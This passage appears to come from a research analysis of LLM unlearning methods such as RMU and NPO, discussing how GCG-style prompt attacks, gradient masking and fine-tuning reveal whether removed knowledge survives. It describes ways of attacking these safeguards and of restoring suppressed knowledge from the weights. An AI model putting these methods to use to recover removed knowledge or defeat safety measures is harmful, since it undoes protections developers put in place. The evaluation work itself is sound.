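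A weak search could still produce matching ratios, because if GCG finds only long prompts, every model gets a low ratio and seems to have forgotten. To rule this out, the same search needs to reach clearly higher ratios on the model with the sink on. Ghosal and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on prompt gradients. When they fine-tuned on part of the books, the model with the sink off relearned the rest at about the same rate as the model never trained on them, while fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps.

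These results apply to a model whose operator controls the sinks. In the tests, the Harry Potter neurons were still in the model, and a different sink took their place. Anyone with the weights could switch the Harry Potter neurons back on, unless the developer had permanently set them to zero.

The compression ratio would be a poor choice for RMU because masked gradients would improve RMU's score. Noise that makes the search fail also makes the shortest known prompt longer, which lowers the ratio and makes the knowledge look more thoroughly forgotten.

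The REPO paper used enhanced GCG to test its method for making language models less toxic. Łucki and colleagues chose that attack's layers and token weights with RMU in mind, so it could fail on another method simply because those choices don't suit that method. As with circuit breakers, a successful attack would show that the defence had failed, but not that any particular knowledge had survived.

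### Reading the empty cells

More than half of the table's cells are marked "not reported". These missing tests leave open whether RMU masks gradients, so they are not evidence against the method.

Some of the missing tests would also be less informative about a language model than about an image classifier. Designers of image defences can run all five tests, and Athalye and colleagues note that the designers of one adversarial-training defence did. For text, some of the signs have no close equivalent and others can appear in a model with no defence, so seeing one is weak evidence of masking. If, hypothetically, a sign appeared in 80% of masked language models and 50% of unmasked ones, seeing it would move an evaluator from even odds to only about a 62% probability of masking.

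The cells marked "no sign" need the same caution. The noise-injection defence that Popovic and colleagues examined masked its gradients but did not show the first sign, because the ten-step attack reduced the network's accuracy further (to 60.6%) than the one-step attack did (to 71.2%).

Counting the "met" cells in each column would also be misleading, because some tests matter more than others. For the claim that no prompt recovers the knowledge, one successful prompt on held-out questions outweighs every other cell. For the claim that RMU masks its gradients, that prompt is only half of the evidence an evaluator needs, and the random baseline matters more than the rest of the table.

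The columns are also not independent. Three of the four rely on enhanced GCG, so a weakness in that attack would affect all three. For instance, if enhanced GCG tends to get stuck on models with injected noise, then the low scores for RMU in the stress test and in the RNA experiments would have the same cause.
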